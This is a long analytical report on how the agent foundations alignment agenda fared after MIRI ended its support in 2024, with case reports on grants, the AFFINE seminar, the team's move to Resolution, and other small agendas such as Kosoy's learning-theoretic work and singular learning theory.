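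Secrecy made the teaching harder. Soares withheld most of his specific ideas about how minds work because he considered them close to insights that would make AI more capable. By Kwa's account, he reasoned that a good group could do good work without these ideas, and that this group was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of telling it more. Members needed his approval to share the ideas he did tell them outside the group. But they were there to absorb his way of thinking, so nobody could easily tell which later ideas were free of it, and Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing anything. When they did talk to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher outside the group, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier had he heard them earlier. Gillen found the rules basically reasonable. Kwa's story still supports the complaint Demski made from a separate part of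 MIRI, because it identifies specific criticism that arrived months late.

Soares, who said he had only skimmed the dialogue, replied that it lacked context. He said he had never offered to be a mentor. By his account, Hebbar had asked him to supervise a few friends, and he had answered that he was happy to provide money but "reluctant to invest significant personal attention". They settled on occasional attention, which neither was glad about. He added that the hopes driving the project had not been his. On concrete problems, he said he had been trying to teach people to follow their own curiosity, and that if he had seen a way to solve alignment through small experiments on a language model, he would have been doing them himself.

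Money and willing trainees were available but the supervisor's time was scarce, as the supervision explanation predicts. Kwa was sure that the group would not have done better without Soares, since access to him was all that set its members apart from other junior researchers. But Kwa's reasons for leaving fit the merit explanation. He thought that agent foundations was progressing too slowly and that alignment could probably succeed without it. He turned to work with faster feedback and later joined METR, which evaluates AI systems.

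### Why MIRI ended its support

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably give policy and public communication a higher priority than research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. They hoped instead for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected.

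Soares and Yudkowsky went further than MIRI as a whole. Both believed that humanity should first find ways to make people more intelligent, and leave technical alignment to those people. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in the same document. She thought that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

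In autumn 2023, a poll of most MIRI researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence. Someone who expects the decisive AI systems within nine years has little reason to train successors who may need that long to become supervisors themselves, however good the agenda is.

In its January announcement, MIRI still promised to continue alignment research, and it repeated in its newsletter soon afterwards that it was supporting various technical programmes. But Demski says the discussions that led to the team's removal took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. In June, MIRI announced in its newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, so its place at MIRI had depended on their confidence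 in it.

The leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Under that arrangement, MIRI would have provided the legal and financial structure, and the group would have spent only money given for its own work. They decided that parting ways made the most sense. One outsider who had drafted an open letter against the decision changed their mind after talking to the team. This person concluded that having its own organisation would let the team raise money and choose its research freely, without depending on a host that had little hope for its work.

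An online commenter asked why people who wanted a pause in AI development would not sponsor research that could use the extra time. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI's leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it themselves, although he or she thought its existence was net-positive. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research and expected to sponsor more.

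Lack of money does not explain the closure. MIRI spent about $5.6 million in 2024 and expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, and it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019. But it wanted to keep two years of spending in reserve while its new policy and communications teams grew, so keeping the researchers would have meant giving up something else, which its leaders chose not to do.

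All this is good evidence for the merit explanation. The people who made the decision had once made agent foundations their priority, had the means to continue, and gave their low hope for the work as the reason for stopping. But their hope depended on both the quality of the research and the time left to finish it. Good research that needs thirty years won't be finished in time if the deadline is nine years away. One MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become foundational to discussions of agency. Someone can believe that and still agree with the closure because too little time remained.

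Earlier failures to train people may have made MIRI's leaders less hopeful. MIRI says it changed strategy because alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. The pace of research depends partly on how many people can do it. A commenter on the January announcement estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried to develop original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and argued that their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. If that is right, more successors might have sped up the slow progress that MIRI counted against the agenda.

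The order of events shows that this cannot be the full explanation. Soares was already reluctant when Hebbar approached him, so the disappointing year did not cause his pessimism, and MIRI did not mention that year in any of its explanations from 2024. Pessimism probably came first and led to limited supervision. That contributed to weak results, which gave nobody a reason to become more hopeful. Another committed supervisor in 2022 could have helped the trainees substantially, but that person would have lost their job in June 2024 along with Garrabrant and Demski, who could themselves supervise such work.

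### The dispute over the work's worth

People who know agent foundations well still disagree about whether it was worth continuing. Ngo argues in the first of his 2026 posts that most alignment research now improves existing systems step by step, which gives little assurance about much more capable ones. Scientific theories sometimes hold far beyond the cases that inspired them, and he considers agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently aims for such theories. He says that he works on it himself and was fairly dismissive of it during his first five years in AI safety.

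He cites *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 paper by Christiano and others, as an example of the research's quality. A logic professor told him that it contained a groundbreaking result that should be in every logic textbook. This second-hand praise suggests that the research produced good mathematics, but doesn't show that it will help to align an AI system. An early contributor to the agenda, who had come up with the main result of a paper on how programs can use Löb's theorem to cooperate, drew this distinction in reply. They saw little connection between such work and the AI systems that companies are developing now, called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and said that they had an allergy to overselling it.

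Another critic doubted that intelligence permits theories like those of physics. If intelligence is too complicated, any neat theory of it must rest on absurd simplifications, and studying human intelligence closely would be more useful. Ngo replied that physics looked just as complicated before Newton, and life before Darwin. A subject we do not yet understand looks messy whether or not it is. He conceded that some fields have stayed messy. His examples are all successes chosen with hindsight, so they show that a simple theory of intelligence is possible, but not that it is likely.

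Kwa had offered a less encouraging precedent, which he heard from the researcher David Bau. In the 1940s and 1950s, John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine on paper and worked out that heredity must be digital, but he got no further. Discovering the structure of DNA required X-ray data, and Kwa thought later advances in biochemistry had basically all come from experiments. In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a reader replied with a long defense of investing in early conceptual work. Kwa then added notes to his text saying that the reply gave important context on the biology and had changed his mind about a similar argument concerning Einstein.

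The commenters on Ngo's post argued about steam engines in much the same way. One pointed out that the engines came more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. Another answered that James Watt's improved engine had depended on Joseph Black's research into heat, though Black was an experimenter and not a theorist in the modern sense. Neither account supports developing a theory for decades without comparing it with working systems. That comparison is easier now than in 2013 because capable AI systems exist.

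Wei Dai, an early contributor to decision theory in this community, criticised MIRI's strategy more than its mathematics. He argued that MIRI had long planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, and that more money in 2016 would have paid for that attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited the plan MIRI had stated around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and what a former employee had told him. Ngo also argued that the plan would have failed safely, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and a team stuck on that step would build nothing dangerous.

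Some of the disagreement comes from where people draw the agenda's borders. One reader thought not much had come out of agent foundations. Another found more promise in other theoretical work, such as computational mechanics, singular learning theory, multi-agent game theory and the use of causal graphs to define agents. Ngo replied that at least the last two count as agent foundations in his view. If the agenda is defined broadly, it has produced more results and has more potential supervisors outside MIRI than if it is defined as roughly the work of a handful of MIRI employees.

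Ngo also wants to use the work for a different purpose from MIRI's. In his second post, he says that both MIRI and Christiano seem to have treated understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build an aligned AI from scratch. Companies have since come much closer to general AI by scaling up neural networks without that understanding, so this purpose is now much less compelling. Ngo instead hopes to use the theory to align the neural networks that companies build. If he is right, MIRI's leaders may have undervalued the research even if they were correct that their original plan had failed.

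Another objection is that any real insight into intelligence might help people build more powerful AI as much as it helps them align it. Ngo says he has intuitions about why conceptual work favours alignment, but admits that he still has to bridge a deep gap here. The same fear motivated MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep its research private and Soares's decision to withhold his ideas from the people he was teaching. Until someone bridges that gap, future supervisors may have the same reason to keep their ideas private.

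## Case report: agent foundations from 2024 to 2026

Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and their colleagues left MIRI at the end of June 2024. They lost their salaries and host organisation but were still interested in the work. They then relied on grants, while a new network that had few mentors tried to train newcomers. Two years after leaving MIRI, several of the group were working together again at Resolution.

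### Two years on small grants

Several people inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to continue roughly the same research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he says he plans to keep working on tiling, the study of when an agent can trust its later self. He wants to use it to find conditions under which AI systems will want to stay safe as they change themselves, and to understand when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He also hopes to publish more than he did at MIRI and to open some of his research calls to the public.

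Demski's applications for grants and jobs had not yet produced anything, so he opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pay monthly. He said he would much rather get money from people who thought his work was important than regularly justify it to grantmakers. One reader calculated that he would need hundreds of subscribers at his highest rate to earn a salary. Demski then added higher rates, and someone promptly signed up for $500.

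Demski was looking for funding when large AI safety funders were reportedly moving away from agent foundations. A donor mentions this trend in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, which explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, an organization that runs a research fellowship.

More substantial help came in 2025 from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the awards. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each further dollar given to each applicant would do, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator. The largest award in agent foundations was $593,000 for the research programme of Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which Mateusz Bagiński created, got $165,000 for technical research, including an early advance of $20,000, and another $79,000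 for algorithm design. Three awards went to related theoretical work: $258,000 to John Wentworth, $202,000 to James Payor and $140,000 to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. These awards total about $1.4 million, or 4% of the $34.3 million that the fund recommended in that round.

MIRI had kept some ties, since the fund named it as the receiving charity for half of Eisenstat's money. Nate Soares, who had helped end MIRI's support for the team, was also one of six evaluators in the fund's main track, which recommended $251,000 for Eisenstat. The fund publishes totals for each track but not each evaluator's opinion, so Soares's view of the application is unknown.

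The main track recommended nothing for AFFINE's algorithm design, but a separate track with three evaluators recommended $64,000. This kind of funding may be safer for an unpopular agenda, because the agenda needs only a few evaluators to believe in it. At MIRI, the team's place had depended on two leaders' confidence.

Demski also took on fellows through MATS, a programme of about three months. MATS's *Abram Demski* lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE and places his stream in Grand Rapids. He and each fellow aim to choose a topic by the second week. Fellows must be able to read and write proofs, and he says that fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. He would consider someone with a great deal of one and almost none of the other, but expects a pure mathematician to struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. Few applicants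 are likely to be strong in both, and three months is not long to make up for a weakness in either.

### What newcomers concluded from MIRI's exit

Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist MIRI used to fund, has argued that MIRI's exit did damage beyond the lost jobs. MIRI had invented the agenda and promoted it for years, so when it "essentially declared defeat", as she puts it, many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. She thinks MIRI's extreme pessimism also reduces motivation, because people reason that if MIRI is right, everyone is doomed anyway, so they may as well assume it is wrong.

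Kosoy considers the first conclusion a mistake because MIRI's own faults were partly responsible for its failures. She credits it with important progress, but says that it was something of an echo chamber, poorly organised and too inattentive to existing research in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. A group without these faults might have done better with the same broad goals. She mostly did not feel comfortable voicing these criticisms while MIRI was paying her, although it never pressed her to keep quiet. Others in her position may also have held back, in which case newcomers heard MIRI's verdict without objections from the people best placed to make them.

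If Kosoy is right, the merit explanation is hard to separate from the preferences of newcomers. On her account, a few leaders become pessimistic about their own programme, newcomers read this as a judgment on the whole field, and supervisors elsewhere who never shared the pessimism lose potential students. She offers no figures on how many people changed their minds, and some evidence points the other way. AFFINE added an online version of its 2026 seminar after an influx of applications for the on-site places. This suggests that a programme of that size had no trouble finding interested people, but it doesn't refute her, because the seminar covered alignment broadly and its applicants had presumably not been put off.

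Kosoy wants theorists to build a community with its own organisations, conferences, training programmes and university labs. She would mostly recruit people with at least PhD-level skills and knowledge. Unlike Demski, she says her programme has plenty of room for strong mathematicians who can make progress on fairly concrete problems, even if they contribute little to the philosophy. A supervisor who supplies the concepts can therefore work with many more people. But those people would still depend on someone else to choose their problems, so most would add results without becoming successors.

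### Thirty participants teaching one another

AFFINE tried to get around the shortage of mentors with a seminar in which newcomers would teach each other. Its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) proposed hosting about 35 people at a chateau in the Czech countryside for a month, then supporting around ten of them for another eleven months. The month would cost $179,520, and the full programme about $1.6 million. By mid-February a private funder had agreed to pay for the month, but AFFINE was still looking for the rest of the money.

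Bagiński was to design the teaching and act as a secondary mentor. He had been a PIBBSS fellow in 2024 under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent about seven years on alignment research at MIRI. The organisers wanted participants to understand the problem well enough to attempt pieces of a solution, explain it to governments or start organisations later. They did not expect new research within the month.

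Several people who had tried to teach alignment commented on the proposal. Johannes Mayer doubted that the organisers knew which skills they were trying to pass on. In his experience, the main difficulty was getting students to seriously try the hard problems. They drifted towards easier problems or studied linear algebra, which may be hard but has a clear path. Bagiński replied that he knew about these difficulties and would put a lot of effort into teaching research skills, but didn't expect most people to acquire them. He thought participants should first learn what others had tried and why it failed.

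Benson-Tilsen wrote that learning to approach the problem probably takes several years, with little feedback, and that the benefits of a single month might be largely wasted unless something longer followed. He therefore urged donors to give at least $240,000, which would also fund a minimal fellowship. Paul Rapoport, who had been through both MATS and PIBBSS, supported the month but worried that a full year might exhaust people unless the organisers ran it very well.

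AFFINE's seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 with thirty participants. The organisers afterwards thanked nineteen mentors, some of whom were there only temporarily. *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, AFFINE's announcement, had named twelve mentors, but only five of them were among the nineteen. The ratio of mentors to participants is therefore a poor measure of how much supervision anyone received.

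Participants arranged much of the teaching through an app, where they marked topics they were willing to explain and others could set up sessions to learn about them. Talks and workshops ran four days a week, and participants organised their own on two other days. The organisers said they chose this design partly because good mentors were scarce, but mainly because they thought that working under a mentor discourages the initiative they wanted and that people understand a subject better when they have to teach it. By their account, participants gained most of their expertise from each other.

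Participants found it hard to believe that nobody would judge them on output, and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through, the organisers called a compulsory session to tell everyone to stop spending so much effort on presentable results. It eventually worked to say outright that the goal was ambitious theory, and that nobody should pick a problem on which anyone could make significant headway in a month. A supervisor normally provides this kind of correction. The thirty participants were able people and free to work on whatever they liked, but they had not arrived at it by themselves.

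Peer tutoring probably works best for ideas that are already written down. A participant can study a theorem for three days and explain it well to six others. It is less clear that participants can teach each other to choose a good problem if none of them has done it before. Collins's laser builders could not learn what they needed from go-betweens who had never built a laser themselves. The organisers seem to agree, because next time they want each participant to have a particular mentor for open-ended guidance. They have not given up on peer teaching, since they also want to schedule less and leave more time for talking at whiteboards.

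A month after the seminar, the organisers asked participants to rate it. On average, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity and 8.1 for its effect on their mental state. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar and had carried out most of the plans they made there.

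These ratings are good evidence that people enjoyed the seminar and made lasting contacts, but much weaker evidence that it taught anyone to do research. Nobody can know the long-term effect of a seminar that ended a month ago. There was no comparison group, and people who give up a month to study alignment in a chateau may well be inclined to like it. Most importantly, someone may sincerely feel that they understand the problem much better and still be unable to choose a fruitful question. Kwa and Gillen spent months in the same group at MIRI and disagreed about whether they had learned much. Finding out whether the seminar produced any successors would require checking in several years who is still working on the agenda and whether they teach. Some participants never intended to do research and came to prepare for work in policy or public communication.

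The follow-up to the seminar was much more modest than originally planned. About a month later, AFFINE asked donors to pay three organisers the minimum wage for two months to follow up with participants and prepare the next event. It had scheduled a second seminar for January 2027. It described a longer fellowship as something it would like to start, so the eleven months that were supposed to follow the first seminar directly had not begun, and there has been no sign of them since. Participants have each other's contact details, but they have not received the years of support that Benson-Tilsen thought they needed.

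### Resolution hires the team

While AFFINE was asking for the minimum wage, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment, were forming a far larger host called Resolution. It launched in June 2026 and then obtained $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The final confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to others. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs.

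Later that year, Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he would be joining the team with Demski, Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni, who had mentored at the AFFINE seminar. They intend to continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. One of their first projects is about trust and draws on *Understanding Trust*, which Demski wrote with Rapoport and another colleague while he had no permanent host. Others are about the nature of concepts and better foundations for game theory.

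The grant is for Resolution as a whole, and agent foundations is one of many areas it covers. Resolution's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told 80,000 Hours that his best guess for what will work is a combination of methods for supervising AI systems, research on how they learn and research on the personalities they acquire. He expects agent foundations to contribute to these, for example by modelling how a system reasons about itself, or perhaps to replace some of them. So Resolution has hired the team even though Irving does not rank its agenda first. It backs several approaches in the hope that success in one or two will be enough.

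For a small agenda, such a host may be more dependable than one whose leaders must believe in the work. Irving said that he would not put everything into the most promising area even if time seemed very short, because extra spending on any one area brings diminishing returns, people will probably still disagree about how much time is left, and researchers need to know that Resolution won't suddenly dismiss them. The last reason is close to a promise not to repeat what happened at MIRI, though no contract backs it. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at first, and the five researchers once again share an employer, so the loss of one grant could put all of them out of work, which was not the case before they joined.

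### A host for people who already have experience

Resolution said at its launch that it did not plan to recruit or develop people who still needed substantial mentorship. It acknowledged that it could reduce their opportunities by hiring some of the experienced researchers who might otherwise teach them or found new groups. It called this unwelcome because healthy sciences have strong ties between generations, which produce new ideas. It asked for suggestions, such as positions for young researchers with their own agendas, and said it was talking to organisations that focus on training.

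The same statement lists a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams among the bottlenecks that keep funders from spending their money. The supervision explanation predicts such a shortage, but an organisation trying to hire these people would be likely to report one anyway. Because part of the grant depends on recruitment, Resolution also has a financial reason to prefer people who can start work immediately over those who need two years of teaching.

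Gillen's announcement differs from the launch statement. The team will first recruit more experienced researchers, and plans to hire interns and juniors later. The two need not conflict, because Resolution gives the directors of its research areas substantial freedom over hiring. But training successors in agent foundations therefore depends on one small team's decision to hire juniors, in an organisation whose general policy is against it.

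So far there has been no news of interns or juniors joining the team. The closest thing is a September 2026 job advertisement for another part of Resolution. *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* invites applications at several levels and says that senior staff may supervise or mentor junior ones. But even hires at the lowest level will typically be strong researchers who can already take a well-defined project from start to finish, and their salary is $236,000, more than AFFINE had budgeted for its entire seminar. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* lists a cofounder of Resolution as a mentor, but he advises on founding organisations and building the field, not on agent foundations.

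Judging by these sums, money no longer seems to be the main obstacle to training people. The full AFFINE fellowship would have cost about 1% of Resolution's grant, and Resolution has a budget for supporting work elsewhere. But the fellowship would also have needed mentors, and two of the first seminar's teachers, Demski and Hänni, now have full-time research posts at Resolution. They may still teach in their spare time, as Demski did through MATS, and whether they do will probably matter more than another few hundred thousand dollars.

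### Could AI stand in for a supervisor?

Resolution expects AI to do a large share of its research, so a young researcher might be able to learn from a model instead of a person. At its launch, Resolution cited AI's recent refutation of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. But it said that models could not yet match the best human researchers in judging which theorems are worth proving.

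Resolution therefore proposes gathering experts, having them make many judgments, and recording their choices so that models can learn from them. It acknowledges that nobody knows how to transfer this kind of judgment deliberately. If the plan works, it would preserve some of a supervisor's tacit knowledge after their career ends, which papers alone do not do. But the models need experienced people to learn from, so the project cannot start after those people have left.

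The agent foundations team expects less from AI. Gillen gives the chance to speed up research with AI as one reason for joining, but says he isn't sure how much it will help. He doesn't suggest that it will replace supervisors. Demski, who was already interested in this kind of work in 2024, is more enthusiastic about the tools themselves. By mid-2026 he had found that with Claude 4.8, an Anthropic model, he could keep making progress in a way he couldn't before.

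AFFINE's organisers expect AI to improve fastest at problems already stated precisely, because correct answers to such problems are easy to reward. They conclude that progress will increasingly depend on people who can find the right questions. Resolution's philosophy advertisement treats it as an open question whether anyone should delegate conceptual work to models, and under what supervision. These views date from a few months in 2026, and any of them may soon be out of date because models have been improving quickly.

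AI could also affect succession without supervising anyone. Students have traditionally earned their place by working out details that senior researchers had no time for, and learned to judge problems in the process. If a model can prove a lemma in an afternoon, a senior researcher needs students less, and the agenda might produce more results each year while training fewer people. But senior researchers could spend the time saved on teaching, and a student who can test ten definitions a week with a model's help may find out sooner which ones are bad. There is no evidence yet on which effect is larger.

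### A pause, and few new supervisors

MIRI withdrew its support in 2024, and the work continued on a smaller scale until a better-funded host appeared. By the definitions at the start of this report, the agenda shrank or paused but was never lost, because people who could supervise it were available throughout. The timing is consistent with the agenda being limited by money and hosts. Demski had little trouble deciding what to work on after he left MIRI, but he struggled to find funding.

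The agenda's revival is harder to explain by people changing their minds about its merit. Gillen accepts much of the reasoning behind the closure. He writes that the team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that he generally gives higher priority to efforts to delay it. MIRI's leaders held similar beliefs and stopped supporting the work, but Gillen thinks it is worthwhile to keep "chipping away" at the knowledge that alignment will need. The change by 2026 was that a large organisation wanted to back many kinds of theory at once and had the money to do so.

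This counts against the supervision explanation for the 2024 decline, since the supervisors were still there and wanted to continue. It fits a weaker claim better, that an agenda can recover from losing its host only while someone can still lead it. Resolution could hire a working team within months because the team's members had not settled into other careers. If they had, the same grant would have funded newcomers with only the existing papers to guide them. But this is a guess, and the two years cannot test it because too few senior researchers left for other careers.

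Very few people became supervisors in these two years, and perhaps none did in the full sense. Bagiński is the best candidate. He went from a fellowship under a former MIRI researcher in 2024 to designing a seminar for thirty people in 2026. Rapoport wrote a paper with Demski, and AFFINE announced him as a mentor. Neither has yet had students who went on to do independent work in the field. Gillen may soon supervise juniors at Resolution, but he learned much of what he knows in Soares's group before the closure. Hänni was already experienced enough to teach in the spring of 2026.

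This count is low, but it covers only two years. In the earlier illustration, five supervisors leave an average of 1.2 successors each over about ten years. If the successors appear at a steady rate, the group should produce an average of 1.2 in two years, and has a 30% chance of producing none. If each supervisor left an average of only 0.8, the chance of producing none would be 45%. These chances are so close that even a definite count of zero would barely help to distinguish a healthy agenda from a failing one.

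## Case reports: three other small agendas

Counting new supervisors in agent foundations does little to show which explanation is right, so it may help to compare agendas for which the explanations predict different outcomes. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has had a willing supervisor for years but unsteady funding. Singular learning theory entered alignment with an established mathematician from outside the field. Shard theory had a mentor who took on new people every year. If supervision decides which agendas survive, Kosoy's should have grown about as fast as she could teach, singular learning theory should have grown quickly soon after the mathematician arrived, and shard theory should have lasted.

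### A supervisor short of stipends

Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, so that researchers can prove an AI design safe under clearly stated assumptions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI, a model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates on what it observes and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power, and much of the agenda tries to fix its faults. For example, AIXI assumes that the real world is among those it considers, but a real agent often cannot simulate a world containing another agent as complex as itself. Kosoy's group deals with this through infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent keeps a set of probability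 distributions for whatever it cannot model exactly and plans for the worst of them.

In one of her examples, an agent sits at a terminal that gives a reward only for the right password, a string of 20 zeros and ones, and each wrong attempt sends it back to the start. This world is simple to describe, and anyone who knows the password needs only 20 keystrokes. But an agent that doesn't know it will need about half a million attempts on average, because there are about a million possible passwords. It is therefore impossible to prove that a good agent learns quickly in every world that is simple to describe and quick to get around in, and someone has to decide which weaker guarantee is still worth proving.

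Researchers disagree about whether more people would speed up such work. Nate Soares argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding more of them to the same programme helps little. Kosoy answered that her agenda has many problems people could work on in parallel, and said she would put considerable effort into recruiting.

Kosoy was already mentoring fellows in the winter of 2022, and in *Agent Foundations track in MATS* (2023) she reports that one of them now held a long-term position working on the agenda. A MATS fellow expanded one of her drafts into *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which is meant for readers looking for a research direction and describes how agents might learn to reach good outcomes together in repeated games. According to her forum page, *Vanessa Kosoy*, she published a reading list in 2023 and video lectures in 2024. Anyone can use these to learn some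 of what a supervisor knows. She had also planned an internship programme in Israel but postponed it indefinitely because of the war.

In February 2025 she proposed a larger programme in *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship*. Two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs, would spend three months on the agenda, with stipends, weekly video calls and a two-week workshop. Applicants would take a maths test, and those admitted would choose a project from her list. She later added that the programme would not run that year for lack of funding, and suggested applying to the PIBBSS fellowship instead. She was a mentor for that fellowship's 2026 summer round, and said that exceptional fellows might get a further paid fellowship with her own group if it had the money.

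Kosoy had time to teach and problems to hand out, but could not pay the students. This suggests that a shortage of supervision was not the immediate limit. Even with the money, her group would have grown slowly. In the earlier worked example, a supervisor who took four trainees a year for five years produced an average of 1.2 successors, and Kosoy's programme would have accepted at most four trainees. Her strict selection might have raised the share who stayed, but a typical project asked participants to write out one of the agenda's existing ideas in more detail, which gives little practice in choosing problems.

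Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consists of her and Alex Appel. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, she asked for about a year's funding to hire and train a third researcher, and raised nothing. The request is undated, but she probably wrote it in 2025 or early 2026. It had closed by 17 March 2026. In it, she names the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the previous year's donors and implies that the fund's money went to CORAL as a group, which fits its $140,000 award in 2025.

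CORAL did have other money. It had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, using money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the British research agency ARIA, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI. Earlier, Lightspeed Grants had given $316,900 for learning-theoretic work through ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit where Kosoy directs AI research, according to the EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*. With five sources of income, CORAL did not depend on a single organisation as MIRI's team had, but the income apparently did not cover another researcher. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names David Manheim, Appel and Gergely Szucs as the team on a project that Kosoy led, and ARIA now marks that project as closed. Kosoy's request names only herself and Appel, so a new researcher might only have returned CORAL to an earlier size.

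The failed request is weak evidence about what donors thought of the agenda. Nobody commented on it, so perhaps few people read it. Donors who did read it may have doubted the mathematics or Kosoy's ability to find the right person. She lists failing to find a suitable researcher as the first risk, and hiring someone insufficiently skilled as the second. A shortage of suitable candidates might therefore have held CORAL back even if it had raised the money.

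Kosoy's position in academia may add to the difficulty. She is a doctoral student at the Technion, an Israeli university, where her thesis research is the same as her work for CORAL. She announced new papers in April and June 2025, so the agenda is active. But a doctoral student cannot normally offer funded PhD places, as an established professor might.

### A mathematician from outside

Singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. AXRP's *31* (2024), a podcast interview with Daniel Murfet, describes it as broad enough to cover deep neural networks. Many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour, so the network can change internally with no outward sign. Watanabe showed how this affects what a Bayesian learner prefers. With n training examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value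 of approximately

nL + λ log n.

Here L is the solution's average error and λ is its learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings work almost as well. Suppose a crude solution has an average error 0.01 higher than an accurate one, but a learning coefficient lower by 5. With 1,000 examples, the extra error adds 10 and the lower coefficient subtracts about 35, so learning favors the crude solution. With 10,000 examples, the extra error adds 100 and the lower coefficient subtracts only 46, so learning favors the accurate one. The switch happens at about 4,200 examples. Researchers call such a sudden change a phase transition, and they hope that finding these transitions during training will reveal when a model acquires a dangerous ability or value.

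Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, established the agenda of applying this theory to alignment, according to Timaeus, the nonprofit that formed around the agenda. He was already an expert in the mathematics but needed alignment researchers to help him see which applications mattered.

In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a 2023 online dialogue, three people who wanted to strengthen the field discussed how to bring in more researchers. One of them pointed out that alignment has many junior people who have read a lot but have no mentor, while other fields have experienced researchers who know nothing about alignment and will never attend a programme for beginners. "Reverse MATS" would reverse the usual mentoring by sending a junior person to assist, say, an information theorist or a complexity scientist, and the two would look for a connection with alignment.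 If they found one, a new agenda might develop.

The assistant would contribute mainly by knowing where others had gone wrong. A busy newcomer might build an entire agenda on the assumption that an AI will adopt whatever goal its training rewards. An inexperienced person who had read the alignment literature could have warned them at the start.

Another participant liked the plan but thought workshops, conferences and personal contacts mattered more than junior assistants, because senior researchers would first have to discover that the problems suited them. Another comment was that money does not persuade academics. They have to believe that a problem is tractable, interesting and open to the methods they have spent years learning. Murfet came up as an easy case, since he seemed to work in a related area and to have some interest in alignment already. Persuading someone with neither would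 be much harder.

Thomas Kwa, who had been in Soares's group at MIRI, replied that the dialogue disappointed him because the participants were designing mentorship programmes and grants while nobody was looking at the technical problems. In his view, all field-building depends on important, tractable problems, and a field acquires shared methods when people with many viewpoints agree on what matters, try different approaches and find one that solves many of the problems. He thought that waiting for newcomers to start entirely new agendas was more helpless than the situation warranted.

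Kwa proposed that the participants first list the most important problems. One of his examples was how to define a goal of limited scope, which people have all the time but nobody can specify. They could then ask which techniques had made progress, and which problems would benefit most from a neuroscientist or a specialist in category theory. One participant agreed, and explained that they had mainly been trying out the website's new dialogue feature. Another reader defended more open-ended work, citing Shannon, Darwin and Faraday, and warned that focusing on narrow problems too early could produce the wrong concepts.

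Singular learning theory had what each side asked for. Murfet brought expertise that alignment lacked, and Timaeus started with a specific question, whether phase transitions organise how networks learn. In 2023 Timaeus acknowledged that the strongest criticism it knew of was that nobody yet knew how common such transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment. It planned to investigate this by starting with small networks in which it could definitely show that transitions occur.

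Timaeus also said at its launch that a shortage of senior researchers and mentors was holding AI safety back. It expected young people to grow into these roles but thought the problem too urgent to wait, so it would also recruit established scientists through concrete projects. It hired research assistants, ran online seminars and planned a course at Melbourne on mathematical methods in AI safety. Its first grant was $142,000 through Manifund, the site where Kosoy's request later raised nothing. Evan Hubinger, one of the four people who led the grant, also advised Timaeus. Knowing grantmakers may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

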